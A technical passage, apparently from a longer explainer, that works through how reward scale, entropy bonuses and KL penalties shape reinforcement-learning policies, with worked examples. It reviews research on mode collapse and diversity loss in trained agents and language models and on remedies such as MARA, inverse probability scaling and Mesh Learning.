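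With continuous actions, the bonus can also be negative. If actions range only from −0.1 to 0.1, the highest possible entropy is log 0.2, or −1.61 nats. Every step then carries a penalty, so the agent tends to end the episode too early.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A bonus of similar size at every step acts like a constant c added to every reward. This constant has no effect on a single choice, but over many steps it adds c times the number of steps to an undiscounted return. It therefore favors longer routes if c is positive and shorter ones if c is negative.

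Suppose one route takes 3 steps and returns 10, and another takes 6 steps and returns 9. Adding 1 to every reward changes the returns to 13 and 15, so the longer route becomes better. This reversal does not depend on entropy. In SIMPLECHAIN, adding 0.06 to the reward for each step would turn the penalty of 0.05 into a gain of 0.01, and even an agent without an entropy bonus would do better by never finishing.

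The constant is harmless if episodes never end, because it then adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. To test this, Yu and colleagues changed SIMPLECHAIN so that episodes did not end and the agent could stay at the last node. All three versions of the algorithm, with automatic tuning of α, learned to spend the optimal 47 of 50 steps there.

### How the designer counts actions

Suppose the designer adds a second button to the parcel robot's yard that opens the same gate as the first. An agent that only maximizes reward behaves as before. But the entropy bonus counts the two buttons as different actions, so the yard now gets the same bonus as the hall, which has two doors. At k = 1 and α = 2, the probability of entering the yard rises from 25 to 38 percent, although the robot cannot do anything new.

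Having m copies of an action instead of one adds log m to the log-odds of its effect. An alternative worth (α/k) log m more offsets this, so duplicates matter less as the reward scale k grows. If the alternatives are exactly tied, duplicates matter at every scale. For example, if two buttons open one gate, a third opens another and the gates are equally good, the agent uses the first gate two thirds of the time for any k.

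Even a change of units can have this effect when actions are continuous. Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of measuring a robot's acceleration in feet per minute squared instead of meters per second squared. The numbers become about 11,800 times larger, which adds log 11,800, or 9.4 nats, to the entropy of every step.

Extra actions can also trap an agent. In another of their examples, a state has one exit and n actions that lead back to the same state, and every action has the same cost c. Without discounting, the agent leaves with probability

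1 − n exp(−kc/α)

at each step. This makes sense only if kc is greater than α log n; otherwise, the value of staying is infinite. With n = 4, c = 1 and α = 1, the agent never leaves at k = 1, leaves 46 percent of the time at k = 2 and leaves 93 percent of the time at k = 4.

A larger test fits this threshold. The agent moved through a grid with a reward of −1 per step and α = 0.4. The number of dimensions varied, and each dimension added two actions. With ordinary soft Q-learning, the agent took very long to reach the goal when the grid had more than six dimensions. The bonus for acting at random is 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of actions. It is 0.99 with six dimensions and 1.06 with seven, so it first exceeds the penalty for a step at seven dimensions.

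Dividing the temperature by the logarithm of the number of actions, as proposed, caps the bonus at α per state. In the grid, the agent then heads for the goal whenever α is less than 1, regardless of the number of dimensions. But the premium does not disappear. In the paper's example, the agent chooses between one direct path and an intermediate state that offers n further paths, all equally good. The standard agent takes the direct path with probability 1/(n + 1), and the corrected agent takes it with probability 1/3 for every n.

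The correction also makes the result depend on how the designer divides a route into steps. With the standard bonus, the open region gets the same premium whether its 16 routes come from four two-way choices or from one 16-way choice, and the preference flips at k = 5.5 in both cases. With the correction, the premium is 4α for the four choices, with the flip at k = 8, and α for the single choice, with the flip at k = 2.

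When only the outcome matters, designers can correct for the number of routes instead. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that an outcome the agent can reach by n routes gets n times the probability it should have. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, remove this excess by adjusting the rewards. Their method assigns a probability to each route to a given outcome and adds α times the logarithm of that probability to the route's return. With 16 equally weighted routes, each route's return falls by α log 16, so together they count as one route. The adjustment depends on the temperature, so a designer who later multiplies the rewards has to leave the adjustment unscaled.

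### The shortest-path limit

As k grows, the bonus for keeping options open becomes negligible next to any difference in return, and the policy concentrates on the best routes. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov used this limit to compute shortest paths. In his model, the agent starts with a random walk on a graph and can change the probability of each move. The objective subtracts the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, and also subtracts ρ for each step until the agent reaches its destination. The KL coefficient is 1, so ρ serves as the reward scale.

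If v(i) is the lowest expected total cost from node i, then z(i) = exp(−v(i)) satisfies a linear equation:

z(i) = exp(−ρ) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ z(j),

where pᵢⱼ is the random walk's probability of moving from i to j. A computer can solve this more easily than the usual Bellman equation, which contains a minimum.

The shortest path from i has some length s(i), so the agent has to pay at least ρ s(i). It can follow that path with certainty for an extra cost of at most C per step, where C is −log of the smallest nonzero pᵢⱼ. Dividing by ρ gives

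s(i) ≤ v(i)/ρ ≤ s(i) (1 + C/ρ).

The extra cost does not depend on ρ, so v(i)/ρ approaches the exact path length as ρ grows. In Todorov's grid example, the farthest squares are 14 steps from the goal. Their estimated path length, rounded down, is 31 at ρ = 1 and 14 at ρ = 50. Todorov warns against making ρ too large, because a computer then cannot distinguish exp(−ρ) from zero.

Network researchers developed the same family of policies under the name "randomized shortest paths". In *Developments in the theory of randomized shortest paths*, Kivimäki, Shimbo and Saerens (2012) find the distribution over routes that minimizes expected cost at a fixed KL divergence from a random walk. Each route's probability is proportional to its probability under the random walk times exp(−λ × cost), where λ corresponds to k/β. They use the expected cost to measure how far apart two nodes are. For large λ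 it approaches the length of the shortest path, which ignores how many other connections exist. For small λ it approaches the average cost of a random walk between the nodes, which in large networks can depend almost entirely on how many neighbors each node has. Intermediate values of λ avoid both problems. *Maximum likelihood estimation for randomized shortest paths with trajectory data* (2021) estimates λ from recorded movements, since real travelers seldom follow the shortest path exactly or move completely at random.

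When several routes tie for best, all of them keep a positive probability in this limit, but the agent may not choose evenly at each fork. If the corridor gave exactly as much reward as the routes through the open region, both actions would be optimal, but the log-odds of entering the corridor would be −log 16 at every k. The agent would enter the corridor 6 percent of the time and the region 94 percent, however large the rewards.

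*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes using two temperatures to avoid this. The agent computes its values at a temperature σ and chooses its actions at a higher temperature τ. In the tied example, the log-odds become −(σ/τ) log 16, so the split at the fork approaches 50/50 if both temperatures go to zero and σ shrinks faster. These policies are not optimal for the entropy objective at any positive temperature, but the paper proves that they converge to one that treats all optimal actions alike, which is not guaranteed for the standard policy.

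## Do equally good means survive as rewards grow?

Equally good means survive at the exact optimum. Two means with the same reward keep the ratio that the reference policy gives them, whatever the reward scale k. With an entropy bonus, means tied for the highest reward stay equally likely. But a trained agent can end up using only one of them, which researchers call mode collapse. This can happen because its model can't represent the right mixture, or because training shifts probability toward one means faster than the regularization can correct it.

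### What the optimum preserves

Keeping the reference ratio preserves little variety if the reference is lopsided, as in the earlier example where the tie stays at 90/10.

GX-Chen and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient β from 0.25 to 0.0001 for a simulated policy with 100 possible outputs, and the policy never came to favor the less likely of two equally correct outputs. More exploration would not change this, because raising the rarer output's probability relative to the common one's does not improve the objective.

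If the rewards differ even slightly, the better output takes over, as in their earlier example where a gap of 0.1 led to odds of 10⁴³ to 1. Some researchers have therefore reversed the penalty, using D(π_ref‖π) in place of D(π‖π_ref), because the reversed form has a reputation for covering many alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum, which in the present notation is

πᵢ = β π_ref(i) / (Λ − k rᵢ),

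where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Means with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio. Near-ties, however, last much longer. For two outputs with equal reference probabilities, a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives the worse output a probability of about 0.5 percent. As k grows further, that probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/k instead of exponentially.

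### Paying more for rare good answers

To keep several good outputs in use, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first picks a threshold for what counts as good. Among the outputs above it, the one that the reference policy most favors becomes the anchor z. Every good output y then gets the reward

R(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ),

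and the other rewards stay as they were. The second term is larger for outputs that the reference rarely produces, by exactly the amount needed to cancel their disadvantage. The optimal policy therefore gives all good outputs the same probability.

For example, suppose two correct answers each have a reward of 1 and reference probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, with β = 0.1. MARA raises the reward of the rarer answer by 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, which makes the optimal split 50/50. Because the threshold can lie below the highest reward, the method can also give equal probability to answers whose rewards are only nearly equal.

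The correction depends on β, so a designer who wants larger rewards has to scale them before applying the correction. Multiplying the corrected rewards in this example by 10 would make the rarer answer 9⁹ (nearly 400 million) times as likely as the common one.

In the simplest test, a small language model had to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. It earned 1 point for either number in the right format and nothing otherwise. With ordinary KL-regularized training, all but one of the runs ended with the model producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favored. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format. The optimum for ordinary training keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the optimum cannot explain such a complete collapse to one number, so the training process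 probably contributed.

A second test used open-ended questions from real chats, with another model scoring the answers. One baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. On held-out questions, GRPO scored 1.32 on average, while MARA scored 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the reversed one. Ten samples contained an average of 3.96 distinct answers with GRPO, 4.14 with MARA under the usual penalty, and 4.62 under the reversed one. These averages have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the reversed version's gain over GRPO is noteworthy. On a measure based on differences in meaning, MARA did not improve on GRPO, and the untrained model scored highest.

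The third test was drug discovery, where a model writes molecules as strings of characters. The baseline, REINVENT, multiplies the reward by a parameter σ relative to the pretrained model's log-probabilities, so σ works like a reward scale. At σ = 128, MARA found 4 to 12 percent more high-reward molecules than REINVENT in four comparisons. At σ = 256, REINVENT found more in three of the four.

These runs also give a small direct test of reward scale. On one of the two tasks, REINVENT found 67 clearly different structures with σ at 128 and 55 with σ at 512, while MARA found about 60 at both settings. On the other task, the same increase in σ lowered REINVENT's number slightly, from 35 to 33, and MARA's from 36 to 31.

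### A policy with only one peak

The optimum discussed so far is the best of all possible policies, but a real agent can only use policies in its policy class, the set that its model can represent. Many robot-control agents, including typical versions of soft actor-critic, choose continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak.

Suppose an action is any real number a, its reward is −(|a| − 1)², and α = 1. The actions −1 and 1 are then tied for best, and the unrestricted optimum is symmetric between them at every reward scale k. A Gaussian policy can only approximate that optimum. At k = 1, the best Gaussian is centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.21, which is wide enough to cover both good actions. Once k exceeds about 3.8, a narrow Gaussian around one of the good actions, with a standard deviation of about 0.36, scores higher. The wide Gaussian chooses too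 many mediocre actions near 0, and the penalty for them grows with k. The two good actions still have exactly equal rewards, but the agent now uses only one of them.

GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the same limit by fitting a Gaussian to a target with two peaks. The Gaussian settles on one peak under the usual direction of the KL divergence and spreads across both under the opposite direction. A distribution that can take any shape recovers both peaks under either direction.

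### Nine valid sequences and a model with a short memory

Language models can represent distributions with many peaks but may still be unable to represent the right one. Dymetman studies this for rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. As in the earlier five-output example, the unrestricted optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to valid outputs as the temperature falls. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. Of all policies that produce only valid outputs, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

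If the filtered model is out of reach, the agent has to trade validity against closeness to the reference. The score of policy π′ minus that of π is

k (validity of π′ − validity of π) − β (divergence of π′ − divergence of π),

where validity is the share of outputs that are valid. For any two fixed policies, a larger k eventually makes the difference in validity decisive, however small it is.

In the five-output example, Dymetman compares two policies. The first is close to the filtered model and 93 percent valid. The second is 98 percent valid but puts 88 percent of its probability on one output. Their divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22, so the second scores higher once k/β exceeds 0.78/0.05, or about 16.

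A toy experiment shows how this can affect training. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The reference policy produces a valid one about 35 percent of the time, and its choice of the last token can depend on both earlier tokens. The trained policy is a bigram model, so its choice of the last token can depend only on the second token, not the first.

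Dymetman started the bigram model near the reference, with an entropy of about 3.1 nats, and trained it at different values of k/β. Dymetman computed the gradients by enumerating all 27 sequences, so they contained no sampling noise. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, equivalent to 7.4 equally likely sequences.

| k/β | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of sequences | Most likely sequences |
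|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 12.4 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.2 | 000 at 97%, 020 at 1.7%, 010 at 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 000 at 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

At k/β = 2, the model still produces many invalid sequences. At 5, it has learned to copy the previous token, which makes the first and last tokens match without storing the first. Copying produces three of the nine valid sequences, and the model rarely generates the other six. From 10 onward, almost all of its output is 000.

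The single sequence 0-0-0 is easy to represent because the model only has to write 0 first and after every 0. To produce all nine valid sequences, it would have to write 0 after the 1 in 0-1-0 but 2 after the 1 in 2-1-2.

This limit explains the loss of six sequences but not the loss of the next two. In a bigram policy that produces only valid outputs, each middle token can follow only one first token, so the policy can produce at most three sequences. Producing 000, 111 and 222 in the reference policy's proportions scores higher than producing 000 alone at every k/β, because validity is the same and the divergence from the reference is smaller. If the reference were uniform, for example, the divergence would be log 9, or 2.2, for the three sequences and log 27, or 3.3, for the single one. The best bigram policy at large k/β therefore keeps three sequences, so the collapse from three to one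 must come from the way training proceeded.

Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to combining a limited policy class with the usual KL penalty, and points out that other bigram policies come much closer to the filtered model. The bigram policy that minimizes the reversed divergence preserves more variety, but only 39 percent of its outputs are valid, so it would hardly suit a user who needs valid outputs.

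The pattern held for eight randomly generated reference policies. At k/β = 50, the average validity was 99.6 percent and the average entropy was 0.23 nats. Dymetman argues that language models in general need much less coordination between tokens to memorize one correct answer than to spread probability correctly over all the correct answers, but presents this as a qualitative prediction and does not prove it.

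### How training can break a tie

Dymetman also trained a model that could see both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered model. At large k/β, training from the reference policy still led to collapse. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate k/β substantially reduced the collapse. The objective and the set of available policies were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the path that training took.

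Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze how such a path can favor one outcome. They assume that the agent stores a score for each outcome, converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula, and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The log-odds of two outcomes then change at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ,

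where the advantage Aᵢ = k(rᵢ − E[r]) is the amount by which an outcome's scaled reward exceeds the current average. For two outcomes with equal rewards, the right side becomes A(pᵢ − pⱼ). As long as they are better than average, the more common one gains on the other, because each outcome's update is multiplied by its own probability.

Suppose the agent chooses two equally good outcomes 30 and 20 percent of the time and a worthless one 50 percent of the time. Solving the equations shows that the ratio between the good outcomes' probabilities grows from 1.5 to 4.8 by the time the agent makes a good choice 99 percent of the time, and to about 38 by 99.99 percent. But getting from 99 to 99.99 percent takes roughly a hundred times as long as getting to 99 percent, because as the worthless outcome disappears, the average reward approaches that of the good outcomes and their advantage approaches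 zero. Collapse continues in this example, but much more slowly than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe.

Without regularization, the reward scale changes only the speed of this process. If k is 10 times larger, the agent goes through the same sequence of policies in a tenth of the time.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that the expected-return objective itself makes collapse inevitable. However, the result depends on the type of gradient step. Natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in probabilities instead of scores, gives

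d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = k(rᵢ − rⱼ)

for the same objective. Under this rule, two tied outcomes keep their initial ratio throughout training.

### What regularization can repair

The proof by Sinha and colleagues also covers only training without regularization. They argue that entropy bonuses and KL penalties merely oppose the pressure to collapse. But with an entropy bonus, the exact gradient is zero at only one policy that gives every outcome positive probability. This is the exponential policy, which gives equally rewarded outcomes equal probability. How quickly training reaches it is still in question.

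If only two tied outcomes remain, with probabilities p and q, the entropy bonus changes their log-odds at the rate

d/dt log(p/q) = −2αpq log(p/q).

Because of the minus sign, the two probabilities move back together. The speed of this correction, relative to the size of the log-odds, is 0.5α near an even split but only 0.002α at 99.9 percent against 0.1 percent, which is about 250 times slower. An agent that has nearly abandoned one of two equally good means can therefore take a very long time to return to it, even though returning would increase the objective. A KL penalty has the same weakness, except that it pulls the agent back toward the reference ratio.

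This would explain why a moderate start helped in Dymetman's experiment. The reward pushes tied outcomes apart with a force proportional to k, while the regularizer pulls them together with a force proportional to α or β. If k/β is large from the start, an outcome's probability can fall close to zero before the regularizer has much effect. If k/β is moderate, the regularizer can preserve several valid outcomes while the agent learns to avoid the invalid ones. If k/β rises afterward, most outputs are already valid, so the reward does little to favor the common valid ones.

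Training can end far from the optimum, as an experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows. An agent on a grid could reach outcome A by 35 routes and outcome B by seven, with the same reward for both. When all routes have equal returns, the optimal policy with an entropy bonus takes each of the 42 with equal probability, so it reaches A 83 percent of the time. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early in training but eventually reached A nearly 100 percent of the time.

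### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the advantage of common outcomes by dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. They call this inverse probability scaling. The gradient treats the divisor as a fixed number. If all rewards are nonnegative and at least one is positive, training without a KL penalty then converges to

pᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ.

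Two outcomes with equal rewards end up equally likely, whatever policy training starts from. If one becomes more common, each reward for it counts for less, which moves the two probabilities back toward equality.

The reward scale k has no effect on this policy because it cancels from the numerator and denominator. In the earlier example with four means worth 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, the agent chooses them 42, 38, 21 and 0 percent of the time at every k. The policy therefore never becomes deterministic, but the agent keeps using the means worth 0.5, so its average unscaled reward stays at 0.86.

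Adding a constant to every reward changes the probabilities here, although it would not affect the exponential policy. If every reward increases by 10, the four probabilities all lie between 23 and 26 percent. A designer who uses this method therefore has to decide which outcome counts as zero.

With a KL penalty, the reward scale matters again. The optimum lies between the reference and the reward-proportional policy, and a larger k/β moves it toward the reward-proportional policy. If the reference is uniform, a larger k/β therefore makes the policy favor the better of two means more strongly, as under the ordinary objective, but the ratio of their probabilities never exceeds the ratio of their rewards.

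In practice, the algorithm estimates the probability of each outcome by sampling a group of answers and taking the share that gave that outcome. It sets a minimum for this share so that rare answers don't receive enormous rewards. Sinha and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter language model on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each problem has many valid solutions, and measured the share of valid solutions it recovered.

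| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs consistent with a set of observations | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures consistent with a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions consistent with given results | 10% | 61% |

Both versions included a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The gains are large but depend on the group size and the minimum value. On the causal task, recovery ranged from 18 to 44 percent across the settings tested, and larger groups did not always help. The method also requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same solution, which is easy for a small graph and much harder for an essay or a long proof. On the grid with two outcomes, the method kept A and B about equally common, but the agent still used only some of the routes to each.

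### When the reward is agreement with oneself

So far, the rewards of tied means have been fixed. In self-consistency training, a language model isn't given the correct answers and instead earns rewards when its own answers agree with one another. More popular answers therefore earn more, so answers that were tied can come to have different rewards. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how much regularization it takes to prevent collapse in this case.

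The simplest model has one question with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample from the same policy agrees with it, and a second term, with coefficient c, pulls the policy toward a uniform distribution. If the reward is multiplied by k, the outcome depends on k/c.

The uniform policy gives every answer the same reward, but it is stable only while k/c is below n. Above that, any small lead grows, and almost every starting point ends with the initially most common answer in a dominant position. If M is the final probability of that answer, it satisfies

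M(1 − M) = ((n − 1)/n) · (c/k).

Since M(1 − M) cannot exceed 1/4, a policy with one dominant answer can exist only if k/c is at least 4(n − 1)/n. Below that value, the policy converges to the uniform policy from every starting point.

For ten answers, the two thresholds are 3.6 and 10. Between them, the final policy depends on the starting policy. At k/c = 5, for example, the equation has two solutions, about 0.24 and 0.76. Suppose one answer is more likely than the other nine, which are equally likely. If its probability starts below about 24 percent, the policy returns to uniform, and if it starts above that, it ends at about 76 percent.

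This makes the effect of reward scale hard to undo. If k rises slowly from a small value with c = 1, the policy stays uniform until k reaches 10. The slightest imbalance then raises the leading answer's probability from 10 to 90 percent. If k falls again, that answer stays dominant until k drops below 3.6, when it still has half the probability.

An entropy bonus leads to similar thresholds. Under natural policy gradient, a policy can be in equilibrium only if

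pᵢ ∝ exp(k pᵢ/α).

This equation is the exponential policy with each answer's probability in place of its reward. It also appears in physics, in the mean-field Potts model, which describes many particles that can each be in one of n states and tend to match the others. Hwang and Hwang use that model's stability limits as the thresholds for the entropy bonus.

With ten answers, solving the equation gives a first threshold at k/α of about 4.6, where an equilibrium becomes possible in which one answer has 73 percent of the probability. The uniform policy becomes unstable at k/α = 10. At that point, the dominant answer has about 99.96 percent of the probability in its equilibrium, compared with 90 percent under the other kind of regularization.

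The thresholds for c depend on the reward. Test-time reinforcement learning, a common form of self-consistency training, samples a group of answers from the model and rewards those that match the most frequent one. For this majority reward, with ten possible answers, groups of 16 and k = 1, Hwang and Hwang calculate thresholds of 0.363 and 0.766, assuming one leading answer and the others equally likely. If the reward is instead the share of the other samples that agree, the thresholds are 0.0875 and 0.243. The majority reward therefore needs about three to four times as much regularization to prevent collapse.

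They also study a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient b times −log of the answer's share of the group. Near collapse, a group of eight that is not unanimous typically has seven copies of the common answer and one other answer. The common answer earns k plus a bonus of b log(8/7), and the other earns only a bonus of b log 8. The rare answer earns more if b log 7 is greater than k, so with k = 1, b must exceed about 0.51.

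To test this, the researchers trained a language model on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66 to 79 percent of the problems that began with some variety in their answers had collapsed onto a single answer by the end of training. With b = 0.6, at most 2 percent had collapsed in each of the six runs. In further runs, the threshold lay between 0.45 and 0.6, consistent with the prediction. If b stayed at 0.6 and only the agreement reward increased, the formula predicts that collapse would return once k exceeded 0.6 × log 7, or about 1.17.

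The bonus added variety, which raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples from 56 to 71 percent. But the accuracy of a single sample fell from 48 to 37 percent. In the model of a single question, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep a correct minority answer in use but cannot make it the most common one.

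## What have experiments with trained agents found?

A direct test of the theory would train the same agent several times, multiply the rewards by a different number each time, and count the means that each trained agent uses. In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues varied the reward scale for soft actor-critic on Ant-v1, a simulated four-legged robot. They measured the robot's return but did not count the means it used.

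### The reward-scale sweep of 2018

At small reward scales, a walking robot's policy became nearly uniform, so the robot moved its joints almost at random and earned far less than it could have. At large scales, it learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became nearly deterministic. It then stopped exploring and got stuck with a poor way of walking. Scales in between gave faster learning and a better final return.

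The best scale differed between tasks. With the temperature α fixed at 1, Haarnoja and colleagues used a scale of 5 for Ant-v1 and three other simulated robots, 20 for a humanoid with 17 action dimensions, and 10 for another with 21. A scale of 5 is equivalent to leaving the rewards unscaled and setting α to 0.2. These scales also depend on the size of each task's original rewards, so the first humanoid didn't necessarily need the most deterministic policy.

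The theory of the optimal policy fits the results at small reward scales but not the low returns at large ones. As shown earlier, a larger reward scale can't lower the expected return of the optimal policy. The same proof works if the agent can only choose from a limited policy class. The robot's poor walking must therefore have come from the training process, as Haarnoja and colleagues assumed when they blamed a lack of exploration.

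The sweep also provides little evidence about how many ways of earning reward the policy retains. The policy sampled each action from a Gaussian and squashed it into the allowed range, so "nearly deterministic" describes a narrow spread around one action in each state. Haarnoja and colleagues also evaluated soft actor-critic by always taking the mean action, which generally gave a higher return than sampling. This removes the policy's randomness at every reward scale, so two policies with the same mean actions would behave identically even if one were much more random.

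A related experiment ran soft actor-critic and a deterministic variant five times each on the second humanoid. The variant's results depended much more on the random seed, which suggests that a deterministic learner is more likely to get stuck with whatever it happens to find early on. However, the variant also differed in other ways, such as using a fixed amount of exploration noise.

Yu and colleagues later lowered the initial temperature from 1 to 0.1, which initially has the same effect on the objective as multiplying the rewards by 10. The algorithm then adjusted the temperature automatically. The lower starting value sometimes helped ordinary soft actor-critic, for example on the two-legged walking and lunar landing tasks. On a harder walking course, it hurt the version that left entropy out of the value estimates. On a car racing task, it hurt the version that subtracted a running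 average from the entropy bonus. Some tasks thus needed more randomness early in training than others, although these results are again returns, not direct measurements of randomness.

The drug-discovery runs described earlier come closer to the ideal experiment because they included a count of distinct molecular structures, which was lower at the larger reward scale.

### Entropy during language model training

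Low entropy is a known limitation of language models trained with human feedback. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists it alongside a loss of calibration, since these models put too much probability on answers that were already likely. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) examines how this training affects diversity.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, explain when entropy falls during training. If the agent stores a separate score for each action, a small policy gradient step changes the entropy in a state in proportion to

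−E[ A(a) · L(a) · π(a) ],

where A is the advantage and L is the action's log-probability minus the average log-probability. Entropy falls if the actions with high advantages are mostly the ones that the agent already prefers. Suppose an agent chooses two actions 90 and 10 percent of the time. If only the common action earns a reward, training lowers the entropy. If only the rare action earns one, entropy rises until the two are equally likely. Training a model that is already good at a task therefore tends to make it less random.

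When a model loses entropy also matters. Petrenko and colleagues trained language models with several algorithms and found that a model's entropy, summed over training, correlated positively with its test accuracy. Runs that lost entropy early did significantly worse on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps. Runs that differed in entropy only near the end performed about equally well. These results fit the idea that randomness helps a model find good solutions, but the runs used different algorithms, so entropy was not the only difference between them.

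Entropy can also depend on how the computer rounds numbers. PPO and similar algorithms compare each action's new probability with its old one, and stop reinforcing a change once the ratio leaves a set range. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding the log-probabilities to a common 16-bit format makes the computed ratio too high on average. The ratios for good but rare actions therefore reach the upper limit too soon, while those for bad actions reach the lower limit too late. Both errors reduce entropy, even though the rewards and the regularization are unchanged. An experiment on reward scale would have to keep such details fixed.

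### When a model loses its strategies

Entropy per token doesn't show whether a model can still solve a problem in several ways, because the model can word a single method in many ways. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) tried to measure the methods themselves in language models that are rewarded when a program verifies their answers. The accuracy of such models sometimes improves for a while and then drops abruptly. Huang and colleagues saw this in two model families and with five training recipes: GRPO, two related algorithms, and GRPO with either of two penalties for leaving the reference policy. The penalties were the usual KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a symmetric variant.

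They define a strategy by how answers respond to training. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer i with respect to the model's parameters. A small training step on answer j, with learning rate η and advantage Aⱼ, changes the log-probability of answer i by about

η Aⱼ Uᵢ·Uⱼ.

If the product Uᵢ·Uⱼ is positive, reinforcing one answer also reinforces the other. Two answers belong to the same strategy if this product is positive and they respond similarly to training on all the other answers.

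To check whether these groups match what people would call methods, Huang and colleagues had one language model solve mathematics problems and another sort the correct solutions by method. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more strongly than solutions that used different methods, which had little effect on each other or worked against each other.

Computing these gradients throughout training would be impractical, so the paper proposes a cheaper index. For a group of G answers, it is

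‖Σ vᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²,

where vᵢ is the gradient with respect to the model's output scores instead of its parameters. The index is 1 if the answers' gradients are mutually perpendicular and G if they are identical. Measurements on two models before this training gave an alarm threshold of 1.013. With 16 answers and gradients of equal length, the index exceeds this threshold once the average cosine between two gradients is above about 0.0009. In a GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early in training, well before accuracy fell. It may therefore be a useful warning, but it measures the similarity of gradients and can't say how many methods remain.

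Huang and colleagues also explain that a penalty may fail to prevent collapse because the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-earning strategy once its reward lead over every other strategy is large enough relative to the coefficient β. For the KL penalty, this follows from the exponential formula, so if the rewards were scaled up, a smaller original gap would be enough.

If two strategies are equally successful, the gap is zero and this theorem predicts no collapse. Training can still favor one of them, as the toy models in the previous section showed. The runs with a KL penalty therefore don't show whether the optimum or the training process caused the collapse. They also don't test reward scale, because GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group of answers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of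 Overtraining*, linking the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model already solves reliably.

Huang and colleagues propose a remedy called Mesh Learning. Before training starts, another language model writes short descriptions of four possible methods for each problem. The model being trained attempts the problem with each description in turn. A second term in the objective compares how much the correct solutions for each method have gained in log-probability since the start of training. A softmax turns these gains into shares, and the term pushes every share toward one quarter. This holds back a method that is gaining faster than the others but doesn't prevent all four from gaining together.

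The table gives the percentage accuracy of a four-billion-parameter model. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3 | 40.0 | 82.2 | 42.3 |
| GRPO with suggested methods only | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 37.8 |
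| Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

Suggesting methods made almost no difference without the balancing term, so the gain doesn't come from the suggestions alone. However, the AIME results are based on only 30 problems per year. The model attempted each one four times, so the gain of 13.4 points on AIME 2026 amounts to 16 more correct answers out of 120. The gain was larger when the model had 128 attempts at each problem. The share of AIME 2026 problems it solved at least once was then 32.6 percentage points higher with Mesh Learning than with the other methods.

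A model could lose most of its strategies without any visible drop in its GPQA score. Huang and colleagues argue that a model needs a minimum number of strategies to stay accurate, but their proof assumes that different questions rarely share an answer. This assumption fails on GPQA, which has only four answer options.

### Restoring entropy after collapse

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, tried to restore randomness to a language model after training had reduced it. They first used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, until the average entropy was below 0.08 nats per token, which corresponds to an effective number of 1.08 tokens at each step. They then trained the model to imitate its own output at a sampling temperature of 1.2, a procedure they call policy reheating. Once the entropy had risen above 0.12 nats, or 1.13 effective tokens, they resumed ordinary reinforcement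 learning.

The imitation target raises each token's probability to the power 1/1.2 and rescales the results to sum to 1. A 99/1 split becomes about 98/2. For a single choice with an exponential policy and no reference, a model that matched this target exactly would behave as if someone had divided the reward scale k by 1.2:

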